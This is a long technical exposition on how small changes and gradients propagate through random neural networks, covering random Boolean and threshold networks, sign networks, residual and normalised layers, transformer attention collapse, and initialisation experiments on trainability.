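For K = 2, the average sensitivity over all 16 rules is exactly 1. The constant rules balance the two most sensitive ones, so a slightly different way of drawing rules changes the phase. *Analysis of random Boolean networks using the average sensitivity* (Schober and Bossert, 2007) considers rules with exactly half their entries on. This excludes the constant rules, AND, and OR, and raises the average sensitivity to 4/3, which makes the network chaotic.

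### What happens at the critical point

At a branching number of 1, one flip leads to one flip on average in every later layer, but its effect usually disappears. In a wide network with K = 2 and unbiased rules, one flip causes no flips in the next layer about 37 per cent of the time. After 100 layers, about 2 per cent of single flips still have an effect, and in those cases about 50 neurons differ on average.

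Schober and Bossert describe a theorem by James Lynch about Kauffman's networks with fixed wiring. If the branching number λ is at most 1, flipping almost any neuron has no lasting effect. If λ is above 1, the effect of a flip either disappears or spreads to a number of neurons proportional to λ^t after t steps.

A large number of initial flips makes the outcome more predictable, but overlap then slows the growth. If a share y of the neurons differs, a neuron with K inputs has at least one flipped input with probability 1 − (1 − y)^K. Under an unbiased random rule it then flips with probability 1/2, so

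y(ℓ+1) = ½[1 − (1 − y(ℓ))^K]

For K = 2, this gives y − y²/2, so a difference of 10 per cent shrinks to about 1.7 per cent after 100 layers. The same kind of compression occurs in a smooth network at the edge of chaos. For K = 3, differences of any size approach 38 per cent.

In *Influence and Dynamic Behavior in Random Boolean Networks*, Seshadhri, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2011) proved that the branching number also determines how flips spread in networks with fixed wiring, at least for a short time. After t steps, the expected number of flipped neurons is I^t, with an error of at most n^(−1/4), where n is the number of neurons in the network. The proof relies on the paths leading away from one neuron forming a tree, since they rarely meet again at first. This limits the result to log n/(4 log K_max) steps, where K_max is the largest in-degree. For a million neurons with two inputs each,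 that is about five steps.

The tree also explains why random wiring matters. Seshadhri and colleagues compared a random network with K = 4 to a square grid in which each neuron has four neighbours. The differences grew in both at first, but on the grid the paths soon met again and the growth stopped.

### Different rules have different critical in-degrees

The critical value of 2 belongs to unbiased random rules. Other rules react to more or fewer of their inputs.

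| Rule | Average sensitivity with K inputs | Critical in-degree |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unbiased | K/2 | 2 |
| Linear: the output depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even | K | 1 |
| Canalizing: one input can fix the output by itself | (K + 1)/4 | 3 |
| Nested canalizing | 1 | Critical at any K |
| Threshold at a random level | 1 | Critical at any K |
| Threshold at zero, weights +1 or −1 | About √(2K/π) | 1.85 on average, if K varies |

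Linear rules are the most sensitive because flipping any single input changes the output. Networks that use them are therefore chaotic once the average in-degree exceeds 1, as Chandrasekhar, Kadelka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stability of Linear Boolean Networks*.

In a canalizing rule, one input fixes the output half the time, whatever the other inputs are. The rest of the time, the other K − 1 inputs follow a random rule with average sensitivity (K − 1)/2, so they contribute (K − 1)/4 overall. The canalizing input matters with probability 1/2, which brings the total to (K + 1)/4. In a nested canalizing rule, the remaining inputs follow another canalizing rule, and so on down to the last input. If the remaining inputs have an average sensitivity of 1, adding a canalizing input gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, so the average sensitivity stays at 1 for any number of inputs.

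Threshold rules are closest to artificial neurons. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the sum is above a threshold. For K inputs and K weights, each +1 or −1, Seshadhri and colleagues divided the sum by K, so that it lies between −1 and 1, and drew the threshold uniformly at random from that range. Flipping one input moves the scaled sum by 2/K, which is 1/K of the range, so it crosses the threshold with probability 1/K. Adding this probability over all K inputs gives an average sensitivity of exactly 1.

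If the threshold is always zero, the sum is near it much more often. In *Criticality in Random Threshold Networks*, Rohlf and Bornholdt (2002) counted 8 input patterns and 24 possible single flips for a neuron with three inputs. Twelve of those flips change the output, so a flip passes with probability 1/2 and the average sensitivity is 1.5. For a large number of inputs K, the probability falls as √(2/(πK)), but the number of receiving neurons rises as K, so the number of resulting flips grows as √K. When the in-degree varies randomly between neurons, the critical average in-degree is 1.849.

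The critical average in-degree also depends on the values of the two states. Brewster and Cluzel's *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) used states 0 and 1 with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and found a critical value of 4π/3, or about 4.19. The same large-K estimate gives half this value for states −1 and 1, because flipping an input then changes the sum twice as much, while the sum's typical spread is only √2 times larger.

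More connections do not always make a network more chaotic. Seshadhri and colleagues also considered rules that require a two-thirds majority for "on" in some neurons and for "off" in the others. Random patterns of many inputs rarely come close to such a majority, so the average sensitivity tends to zero as K grows. It is 1.5 when every neuron has K = 4 inputs, but only 0.79 when the in-degree follows a power law with the same average, so that a few neurons have very many inputs. The average in-degree therefore determines the phase only if the average sensitivity rises linearly with K.

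These calculations also assume that on and off are equally common. In one simulation with K = 10, raising every neuron's threshold from 0 to 0.01 turned a chaotic network into an ordered one, in which differences grew at first and then vanished. The higher threshold turns every tie into "off", so fewer neurons are on after each step, until hardly any are close enough to their thresholds for a single flip to matter. As with signal strength in smooth networks, one must first find the state the network settles into and then calculate the sensitivity there.

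### Fully connected sign networks

In a wide, fully connected network with sign neurons and Gaussian weights, small changes always grow. Suppose a share ε of the neurons in one layer differs between two inputs. The average product of the two outputs is then 1 − 2ε, because each matching neuron contributes 1 and each flipped neuron −1. Without biases, this is also the correlation between the two pre-activations of any neuron in the next layer. Two Gaussian variables with correlation C have opposite signs with probability arccos(C)/π, so the share of flipped neurons becomes

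ε(ℓ+1) = arccos(1 − 2ε(ℓ))/π

This is equivalent to the formula that Li and Saad give for the average product. For small ε, arccos(1 − 2ε) is about 2√ε, which gives

ε(ℓ+1) ≈ (2/π)√ε(ℓ)

The square root makes small differences grow the fastest. If one neuron in 10,000 flips, the shares in the following layers are:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons flipped | 0.01% | 0.64% | 5.1% | 14% | 25% | 33% | 39% |

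The share then approaches 50 per cent, where the two signals are unrelated. One flip among N neurons causes about (2/π)√N flips in the next layer, or 64 in this example. If the weights are all +1 or −1, Rohlf and Bornholdt's formula gives about 80. The number is lower for Gaussian weights because many of these weights are close to zero.

Changing the weights has a similar effect to changing the inputs. Removing 1 per cent of the weights at random and rescaling the rest flips about 3 per cent of the neurons after one layer. Li and Saad found that random ReLU networks are more robust than sign networks to pruning and to rounding each weight to one of two values.

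Random biases can't create an ordered phase in an infinitely wide sign network. They make the two pre-activations more similar, which multiplies the ε in the square root by σ_w²/(σ_w² + σ_b²), but a small enough difference still grows because its square root shrinks more slowly than the difference itself. At finite width, the smallest possible difference is one neuron. With 100 neurons per layer, one flipped neuron causes fewer than one flip in the next layer on average only if the bias variance is more than about 40 times the weight variance.

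Without biases, the expected number of flips falls to 1 when N is about 2.5, although the Gaussian approximation is crude for so few inputs. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) places the transition to chaos at a similar size, N ≈ 2, using a different method and neurons that update one at a time. According to the paper, the number of neurons in a fully connected network has a similar effect to the in-degree in a sparse one.

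### Why smooth neurons are less affected by the in-degree

The difference comes from how a neuron responds to a small change in its input. Suppose each neuron has K inputs, with weights of variance 1/K. If one sending neuron changes by a fixed amount, the input of each receiving neuron changes in proportion to 1/√K.

A smooth neuron's output changes in proportion to the change in its input, so the total squared change over the K receiving neurons does not depend on K. Similarly, the total in a fully connected layer does not depend on the layer's width.

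A small input change either leaves an on/off neuron's output the same or flips it completely. If each neuron has K connections, the output flips when the neuron's input was within about 1/√K of the threshold, which has probability proportional to 1/√K. The expected number of flips among K neurons, and so the total change in their outputs, is proportional to K × 1/√K = √K.

Changing the weight variance cannot compensate for this. Without biases, multiplying all the weights of a sign neuron by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged, because the sum keeps its sign. The phase therefore depends only on the in-degree and the shape of the weight distribution. A smooth network can reach its critical point at almost any in-degree by adjusting σ_w².

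Tanh neurons behave almost like on/off neurons when their weights are very large. At σ_w² = 100 without biases, nearly all neurons are saturated, and a change affects mainly the few that are close to zero. The growth factor is then about 5.5, and it grows in proportion to σ_w as the weights get larger. In the limit of infinite σ_w, tanh becomes the sign function and the growth factor becomes infinite.

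Experiments with recurrent networks show the same contrast. In reservoir computing, a random recurrent network receives a stream of inputs, and training adjusts only a final layer that reads the network's state. In *On Computational Power and the Order-Chaos Phase Transition in Reservoir Computing*, Schrauwen and colleagues report that performance depends strongly on connectivity when the neurons are binary. Earlier work had not observed this dependence for analog neurons. They found that binary networks perform worse when each neuron has many incoming connections, and traced this to a transition between order and chaos that differs in kind from the one in analog networks.

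The best in-degree for such tasks is close to the critical value, but not always equal to it. In *Optimal Connectivity of Random Boolean Networks for Reservoir Computing*, Vibe, Hubin and Nichele (2026) tested 7,560 designs with 512 neurons and unbiased random rules. Without input, the critical in-degree for these networks is 2. The networks had to recall the majority or the parity of a few bits from several steps earlier. For the majority task, the best average in-degree was 2.5 when 4 neurons received the input, and between 1.75 and 2 when all 512 did.

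## Skip connections, normalisation and attention

In all the networks described so far, a change reaches the next layer only through random weights, so it keeps its size over many layers only if χ is very close to 1. Most modern deep networks relax this requirement with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which reset the strength of the signal. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have both, along with attention layers that pass information between parts of the input.

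### The Jacobian of a residual layer

A layer with a skip connection, or residual layer, computes

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + α F(x(ℓ))

Here F, the branch, is an ordinary layer or a short stack of layers, and α sets its strength. If J is the Jacobian of F, the Jacobian of the whole layer is I + αJ, where the identity matrix I passes every change on unaltered. A small change δ becomes δ + αJδ, whose squared length is

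|δ|² + 2α δ·Jδ + α²|Jδ|²

The branch's weights have mean zero and are independent of δ, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to α²χ|δ|², where χ is the growth factor of the branch alone. Each layer therefore multiplies the expected squared size of the change by 1 + α²χ, and L layers multiply it by (1 + α²χ)^L.

This growth is exponential in depth when α = 1, for any χ above zero. When α = 1/√L, the total growth is (1 + χ/L)^L, which stays below e^χ at any depth. The table shows how much the size d grows when χ = 1.

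| Branch strength α | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 145 |
| 1/√L | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/L | 1.05 | 1.005 | 1.0005 |

With α = 1/√L, the weights no longer need precise tuning. A change stays within a factor of ten of its original size at any depth for any χ from 0 to 4.6, whereas a plain network of 1,000 layers needs χ within half a per cent of 1 to achieve this.

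The scaling also limits how unevenly the network stretches different input directions. For Gaussian weights and χ = 1, a residual layer with small α adds about 2α² to the relative variance of the squared singular values. With α = 1/√L, the total over L layers is therefore about 2, compared with 200 for 100 plain ReLU layers.

These results require independent weights in each layer. *ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) considers the opposite case, a network with one linear neuron per layer and the same weight w throughout. Its Jacobian is (1 + αw)^L. With w = 1 and 100 layers, α = 1/√L multiplies an input change by about 14,000, while α = 1/L keeps the growth bounded, at about 2.7. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding limits for very deep networks. The signal follows a smooth path through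 the layers when α = 1/L and the weights are near-identity, and a random path when α = 1/√L and the weights are random and independent.

ReZero, proposed by Bachlechner and colleagues, gives each layer its own α, which starts at zero and changes during training. The untrained network therefore passes on its input unchanged and has perfect dynamical isometry, even with ReLU. At first only the α values receive a gradient, and the branches begin to learn once these values move away from zero. In tests on small photographs, 32-layer ReZero networks fitted the training data 7 to 15 times faster than three other designs, and a 10,000-layer network also fitted the data. Accuracy on new images improved less consistently. In standard image networks, ReZero raised the error from 6.27 to 6.58 per cent at 56 layers and lowered it from 6.24 to 5.93 per cent at 110.

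### Branches at full strength

Early residual networks used α = 1. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) calculated how signals and small changes grow in such networks, and found that this growth depends on the activation function.

With tanh, each branch adds a bounded amount to the signal, so the signal strength q grows in proportion to depth. As q grows, more neurons saturate and the mean squared slope falls as 1/√q. The growth factor at layer ℓ therefore exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to 1/√ℓ. Over L layers these amounts add up to a total proportional to √L, so the squared size of a change grows roughly as e^(A√L). For the simplest version, x + tanh(Wx + b), A = 1.06σ_w. With σ_w = 1, the leading term gives a change about 200 times larger after 100 layers. This is far less than the 10¹⁵ in the table, but the growth is still faster than any power of depth.

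The correlation between two inputs also changes slowly. It approaches its final value as a power of depth, with an exponent between −0.36 and −0.5, whereas in a plain tanh network away from the edge of chaos it does so exponentially.

With ReLU nothing saturates, and the squared sizes of both the signal and a small change grow by a factor of 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2 per layer, where σ_w² and σ_v² are the variances of the two weight matrices in the branch. The change keeps its size relative to the signal, but both eventually become too large for the computer to represent. In Yang and Schoenholz's simulations with σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, the values overflowed after about 100 layers. The formula gives a similar depth, with the mean square exceeding the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 108 layers.

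Yang and Schoenholz then trained such networks on handwritten digits. For tanh, the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy was inversely proportional to depth, as expected if e^(A√L) must stay below a fixed limit. For ReLU, the best networks had the strongest growth that did not overflow. Minimising the growth of small changes is therefore not always best, and the right weight variance for a residual network depends on its depth.

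### What remains of the dependence on width

Skip connections do not by themselves remove the random variation between networks of limited width. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, studied ReLU networks in which the skip connection has a coefficient a as well:

x(ℓ+1) = a x(ℓ) + α F(x(ℓ))

The branch has χ = 1, so a² + α² = 1 keeps the mean squared signal constant in infinitely wide networks. When depth L and width N grow together, the logarithm of the squared signal becomes Gaussian, as in plain networks. The main part of its variance is

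β = (L/N) × (5α⁴ + 4a²α²)/(a² + α²)²

With a = 0, this equals 5L/N, as in a plain ReLU network. The derivatives of the output with respect to the input behave the same way.

Skip connections also create correlations between layers, which increase the variance. A neuron that is active in one layer tends to stay active in the next, because the skip connection carries its value forward. Slightly fewer than half the neurons are active on average. When few neurons are active, the branch is weak and changes the signal little, so the network tends to stay in that state longer.

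Li and colleagues remove both effects by giving each neuron a random sign that determines whether it passes on positive or negative values. They call the result a balanced residual network. The table compares the variances when depth equals width.

| Network | Variance of the logarithm of the squared signal |
|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 5 |
| Ordinary residual, a = α = 1/√2 | about 5.4 |
| Balanced residual, a = α = 1/√2 | 2.25 |
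| Balanced residual, a = 1, α = 1/√L | about 4/N |

An ordinary residual network with equal coefficients is thus no more predictable than a plain one. In the last row, weakening the branches with depth removes the dependence on L. For an ordinary network with this scaling, the formula for the correlations between layers adds less than 3/N. At a width of 100, the squared signal would then typically vary by less than 30 per cent at any depth. These estimates extend the formula beyond the fixed coefficients for which Li and colleagues derived it. Their result for ordinary residual networks, unlike the one for balanced networks, also relies on the conjecture that the direction of the signal is nearly uniformly random. Their simulations support this conjecture.

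### What normalisation does to a small change

A normalisation layer rescales the signal to a fixed strength. The simplest kind, RMSNorm, divides the values in a layer by their root mean square r = |x|/√N. A small change δ alters r by x·δ/(Nr), so the change in the normalised values x/r is

(1/r) [δ − x (x·δ)/|x|²]

The expression in brackets is δ without its part along the signal x, so normalisation removes that part and divides the rest by the signal's strength. If all values rise by 1 per cent, the change disappears. A random change loses only about 1/N of its squared length, so normalisation just divides its squared size by q = r². LayerNorm, the usual choice in transformers, also subtracts the mean of the values, which removes any uniform shift.

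In a plain network without biases, normalising the pre-activations makes the growth factor χ independent of the weight variance, because larger weights amplify the change and the signal equally. The factor is then 1 for ReLU and 1.18 for tanh, so the tanh network is chaotic at any weight variance.

The effect differs when normalisation acts only on the input to a residual branch, a design known as pre-norm. The skip connection then carries the signal forward without normalising it. If a ReLU branch adds a fixed amount s to the signal strength in each layer, it also adds s/q to the growth factor:

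1 + s/q = (q + s)/q

The change grows by exactly the same factor as the signal strength, so it keeps its size relative to the signal. If q and s both start at 1, the signal and the change each grow only about tenfold in size over 100 layers. The weight variance affects how fast they grow but can't make the growth exponential.

How fast a change grows thus depends on how quickly the contribution of each branch declines with depth.

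| Residual branch | Amount by which the growth factor exceeds 1 at layer ℓ | Squared size after L layers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, full strength | Constant | Exponential in L |
| Tanh, full strength | Proportional to 1/√ℓ | Exponential in √L |
| ReLU with normalised input | Proportional to 1/ℓ | A power of L |
| Any, with α = 1/√L | χ/L | Bounded |

### Batch normalisation

For each neuron, batch normalisation subtracts the mean over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. In a plain network, this can make small changes grow exponentially.

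In a ReLU network given a large batch of unrelated examples, each neuron's mean output accounts for 1/π, or about a third, of its mean square. Batch normalisation subtracts this mean, which all the examples share, and scales the remainder back up to full strength. This magnifies all differences between examples, including very small ones. The growth factor is π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, at any weight variance, the same as for ReLU with its average output subtracted. After 100 layers, a change would be about 200 million times larger if it stayed small enough for the linear rule to apply.

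A skip connection prevents this. If batch normalisation acts only on the branch's input, the variance of the signal over the batch grows in proportion to depth, and the branch at layer ℓ adds only about 1.47/ℓ to the growth factor. If the signal's initial variance equals the variance one branch adds, a change grows about 26-fold over 100 layers while the signal grows about tenfold, so the change grows only 2.6-fold relative to the signal.

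### How different tokens stay

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of values. It alternates attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with MLP layers, which are small fully connected networks that process each token separately. Each layer has a skip connection.

In an attention layer, token i receives a weighted average of all the tokens' values, multiplied by two random matrices. The weights A_ij are positive and add up to 1. Each weight increases with a score that compares a "query" computed from token i with a "key" computed from token j.

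If the query and key matrices have a small variance, all scores are close to zero and each of the n tokens gets a weight of about 1/n. Every token then receives the same average, so without a skip connection, a single attention layer would make all tokens identical. A skip connection preserves the differences between tokens, but the part they share still grows, so their correlation rises. Suppose normalised tokens start with strength 1 and correlation 0.2, and attention adds at most 0.1 to the signal strength per layer, which is close to the usual value in an image transformer. After 100 attention layers, their correlation is about 0.9.

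This process is called rank collapse. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, modelled the tokens as interacting particles and found that they collapse without MLP layers. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that rank collapse also hinders training. When all tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so the query and key matrices have no effect on the output and receive no gradient.

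Tokens do not always merge. Fedorov and colleagues studied attention layers with random value matrices, branches scaled by 1/√L and normalisation after each layer, but no MLPs. They proved that two tokens eventually become either identical or exactly opposite. Which outcomes are possible depends on the number of values per token and on how heavily attention weights similar tokens. In simulations with more than two tokens, opposite groups also appeared. Earlier models with fixed, non-random weights had predicted a single cluster.

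### Two ways for attention to fail

*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2026) identifies a second problem at the other extreme, called entropy collapse. If the query and key matrices have a large variance, each token puts almost all its attention weight on a few others. This preserves differences between tokens, because different tokens attend to different ones, but it makes training unstable.

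Their theory treats attention like the Random Energy Model, a model from physics in which a system chooses among many states with random energies. At high temperature the system spreads over very many states, and below a critical temperature it freezes into a few. For attention, the spread of the scores plays the role of inverse temperature. With n independent Gaussian scores, the transition occurs when their standard deviation reaches

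s_c = √(2 ln n)

When the standard deviation s is below the critical value s_c, no single token has a substantial share of the weight in the limit of many tokens. Above s_c, the sum of the squared weights averages 1 − s_c/s. At twice the critical value this average is 1/2, the same sum as when two tokens share all the weight equally.

For normalised tokens with correlation C, the relevant standard deviation of the attention scores is σ_Qσ_K√(1 − C), where σ_Q² and σ_K² are the scaled variances of the query and key matrices. The factor √(1 − C) appears because the part shared by all keys shifts every score equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A standard image transformer with 196 tokens has σ_Q = σ_K = 0.55, so the standard deviation is at most 0.31, far below the critical value of 3.2. With C = 0.2, the query and key weights would each have to be about 3.4 times larger to reach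 the critical value. As tokens become more alike, their scores become more equal, so rank collapse reinforces itself.

In the low-variance regime, Giorlandino and Goldt calculate how strong the skip connection must be for differences between tokens to survive. They use their full theory, which includes LayerNorm and MLPs, to draw diagrams of which combinations of initial settings should make a transformer trainable.

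### How a change to one token spreads

Tokens can become alike even if a change to one token survives, so whether the change survives must be calculated separately. With uniform attention, a change to one token reaches each of the others with weight 1/n. If σ_OV² is the combined variance of the two matrices in the attention branch and q is the signal strength, each token receives a squared change of σ_OV²/(n²q) times the original. The total over all n tokens is σ_OV²/(nq). With 196 tokens, σ_OV² = 0.1 and q = 1, this is 0.05 per cent of the original squared change. The changed token keeps almost all the change through its skip connection.

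The part of the change that spreads is the same for every token, so later attention layers add it up instead of averaging it away. Each attention layer multiplies the squared size of this shared part by 1 + σ_OV²/q but leaves the rest almost untouched.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, combined these effects with those of the MLPs. For pre-norm transformers and a small σ_OV²/n, the mean squared response grows with the number of blocks b (one attention layer and one MLP each) as

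b^ζ, with ζ = ½σ_M² / (½σ_M² + σ_OV²)

where σ_M² is the combined variance of the two weight matrices in the MLP. Stronger attention lowers ζ because it adds to the signal, by which normalisation then divides the change. ζ can never exceed 1, so no choice of weight variance leads to exponential growth.

With the usual initial weights, ζ is about 0.66. If the signal strength starts at 0.5, a change to one token grows about 17-fold in squared size over 128 blocks, while the signal strength grows about 73-fold, so the change halves in size relative to the signal. The part shared across all tokens reaches only about 2 per cent of the total. With four times the usual σ_OV, it would be about half by the same estimate. Alekseev needed a fuller version of the theory in that case.

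The position of the normalisation layer also matters. The original transformer normalised the signal after adding the branch, which is called post-norm. Each attention layer then strengthens what the tokens share, and the normalisation weakens everything else. If the tokens are already alike and σ_OV² = 0.1, the squared size of a change to one token shrinks by a factor of 1.1 at every attention layer, so less than 1 per cent of the change's original size remains after 100 layers. Bachlechner and colleagues found a similar problem in the Jacobian of random post-norm transformers. Its singular values were close to 1 in shallow networks, but many fell to the limit of machine precision in deep ones.

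Some recent transformers replace LayerNorm with a function such as tanh(gz), where g is an adjustable gain. This function does not divide by the signal strength, so the change grows exponentially in √b, as in the tanh networks of Yang and Schoenholz. Alekseev compared both predictions with gradients measured in random image transformers of 128 blocks. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements. The theory assumes that each token attends equally to all the others, but in most language models a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

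In short training runs on small photographs, transformers with the S-shaped error function instead of LayerNorm learned more slowly as depth increased, and beyond a certain depth they failed to learn. A smaller gain raised this depth limit, but too small a gain slowed learning. Pre-norm transformers learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. Alekseev ran each setting only once, which is enough to show the broad trend but not small differences.

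Other designs control the size of the signal directly. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, chose the initial weights and branch strengths so that outputs and gradients keep a variance of 1 throughout the network, and trained transformers with 1,000 layers.

The theory of random pre-norm transformers predicts that small changes grow fastest in the first layers, where the signal is weakest. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found the same early growth in a working language model. Small changes around a single token grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In random pre-norm transformers, changes do not shrink in absolute size in the last layers. In the middle layers of the language model, the size of the changes was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, down to the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic.

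## What the theory predicts about training and trained networks

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Each step uses the gradient of the loss, which travels back through the same layers that carry the signal forwards. The theory of small input changes therefore also predicts which random networks can start to learn, but its predictions become less certain once training has changed the weights.

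### Gradients and the transposed Jacobian

Let g(ℓ) be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the pre-activations of layer ℓ. The chain rule of calculus gives

g(ℓ) = D(ℓ) W(ℓ+1)ᵀ g(ℓ+1)

where ᵀ stands for the transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Repeating this step from the output back to the first layer gives g(0) = Jᵀ g(L), where J is the Jacobian of the whole network. A small input change δ travels the other way and becomes Jδ.

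J and Jᵀ have the same singular values s_i. If δ has a random direction, the network multiplies its squared length by

Σ_i s_i² ζ_i² / Σ_i ζ_i²

where the ζ_i are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A gradient that starts at the output in a random direction grows by the same expression with different ζ_i. This is Caesar's proof that forward perturbations and gradients follow the same law, and it holds at any width and for any activation function or weight distribution. The two growth factors have the same distribution but can have different values, so a network may shrink a given input change and enlarge a given gradient.

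The derivative with respect to a single weight W_ij is g_i(ℓ+1) φ(z_j(ℓ)). Once the signal has settled, the second factor has about the same typical size in every layer, so the weight gradients change with depth as g does.

Caesar measured this in tanh networks of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05. On the infinite-width edge of chaos, where σ_w² = 1.761, the median squared length of the gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output. On the corrected edge, where σ_w² = 1.884, it was 0.83 times. For the networks on the infinite-width edge, the middle half of the values lay between 0.015 and 0.43, but the mean was 1.6.

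The proof requires a random direction at the output, but the gradient of a real loss depends on the network's output. Caesar therefore repeated the measurement with the loss for recognising MNIST digits, using 2,000 uncorrected networks and four images per network. The median was 0.076 for the real loss and 0.078 for a random direction.

The effect is much larger far from the edge. At σ_w² = 1, the infinite-width theory predicts that the squared gradient falls to a few trillionths of its starting value over 96 layers, so the first layers receive almost no information about the error.

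Training combines the gradients from many examples, so the gradients for similar examples must also agree. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated that the average product of the gradients for two different inputs shrinks by a factor of e every ξ_c layers. In the chaotic phase, each gradient grows as it travels back through the network while this average product shrinks, so in the early layers even similar images produce unrelated changes to the weights. Smaller training steps can compensate for large gradients, but they can't make the gradients agree.

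### How deep a plain network can train

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the prediction on fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers, weight variances from 1 to 4 and σ_b² = 0.05. They trained the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two training algorithms, for 200 to 14,000 steps, and recorded accuracy on the training data. In every case, networks learned only at depths up to about 6ξ_c. Networks closer to the edge also appeared to learn faster.

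At σ_w² = 1, where ξ_c is 3.6 layers, the limit of six depth scales is about 22 layers. Training 300 layers requires a ξ_c of at least 50 layers, which on the ordered side of the edge means a σ_w² of about 1.67 or more. Over six depth scales in the ordered phase, the squared size of a small difference falls by a factor of about 400, and its size by a factor of about 20. Schoenholz and colleagues did not explain why training stops working at about this point.

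The experiment tested whether networks can fit their training data, not whether depth improves them. The networks that trained reached 98 per cent accuracy on new MNIST images but only 55 per cent on CIFAR-10.

*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar result for ReLU networks. With 256 neurons per layer and the critical weight variance of 2, they remained trainable on MNIST at a depth of 100 layers.

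The most extreme test used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. According to *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Xiao and colleagues extended the mean-field theory to such networks in 2018 and trained one with 10,000 layers, which shows that great depth does not by itself prevent training. If the limit of six depth scales applies to these networks too, ξ_c must be at least about 1,700 layers, so χ must lie within 0.06 per cent of 1.

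### Very narrow networks

*Optimal Initialization in Depth* tests its correction for narrow networks, called Lyapunov initialisation, which sets the Lyapunov exponent to zero. The main test used 100-layer networks with 10 neurons per layer, leaky ReLU with α = 0.1, and MNIST digits. For Gaussian weights, the correction raises σ_w² from 1.98 to 2.64. Without it, the typical signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its original length.

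Each method was tested on 100 random networks, which were trained for 200 passes through the data. Most networks either failed to learn or reached more than 85 per cent accuracy, and the correction made success much more likely. Choosing the best of several random starts helped during the first few passes, but networks without this selection did better later.

A second test used networks with 60 layers of two neurons each to learn the polynomial x⁵ + x² − x between −1.5 and 1.5. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of about 3.19. The table gives the median error over the best 80 of 100 networks.

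| Initial weights | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, usual variance | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.18 |
| Orthogonal, usual scale | 3.20 | 3.17 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian, zero exponent | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.63 |
| Orthogonal, zero exponent | 2.57 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Orthogonal, zero exponent, best of several | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The second row limits what one can conclude from the theory. Orthogonal weights at the usual scale have an exponent of −0.533 at this width, so before training, the typical signal shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁴ of its original length after 60 layers. This poor starting point caused a long delay but didn't prevent learning, and these networks ended slightly ahead of Gaussian networks with an exponent of zero.

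### Separating the causes of better training

Caesar's initialisation rule, Crinit, lets several parts of the theory be tested separately. It chooses the operating point (the position on the edge of chaos) so that the network compresses differences by one nat over its depth. It adds the 1/N correction for width. It also gives the first layer smaller weights than usual, so the signal has its steady strength from the start.

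Caesar trained tanh and ReLU networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, without normalisation or skip connections. Each entry in the table is the average accuracy of 100 networks on new images, with the learning rate chosen in a pilot run for each rule and depth.

| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, σ_w² = 1, no biases | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Tanh, infinite-width edge at Crinit's operating point | 95.1% | 89.3% |
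| Tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| Tanh, orthogonal weights, σ_w² = 1, no biases | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Tanh, Crinit with orthogonal weights | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The last entry leaves out 21 networks whose training diverged. At a third of the learning rate, none diverged, and the average was 91.1 per cent.

Crinit has a large advantage over the usual tanh rule at 96 layers, but the width correction accounts for little of it. Removing the correction lowers the accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. At 32 layers, Caesar compared 1,000 pairs of networks and found an average accuracy of 95.15 per cent with the correction and 95.14 per cent without it. The corrected networks learned slightly faster, reaching 85 per cent accuracy on the training data in 158.5 steps instead of 165.7.

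The theory suggests that the effect is so small because gradients shrink only moderately without the correction, and training evidently still works when they do. At this operating point, the squared gradient in an uncorrected network typically falls to about 0.17 of its value over 96 layers, so the gradient's length falls to about 0.4 of its value. In another test, on tanh networks with 96 layers, width 32 and no biases, accuracy rose as σ_w² increased to about 1.06, then stayed level up to 1.5. A network therefore doesn't have to start exactly on the edge to train well.

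The operating point matters more. In a small scan of tanh networks with 96 layers and width 64, using two networks per setting, accuracy fell from about 90 per cent with half a nat of compression to 82 per cent with 2.3 nats and 36 per cent with 3.5 nats.

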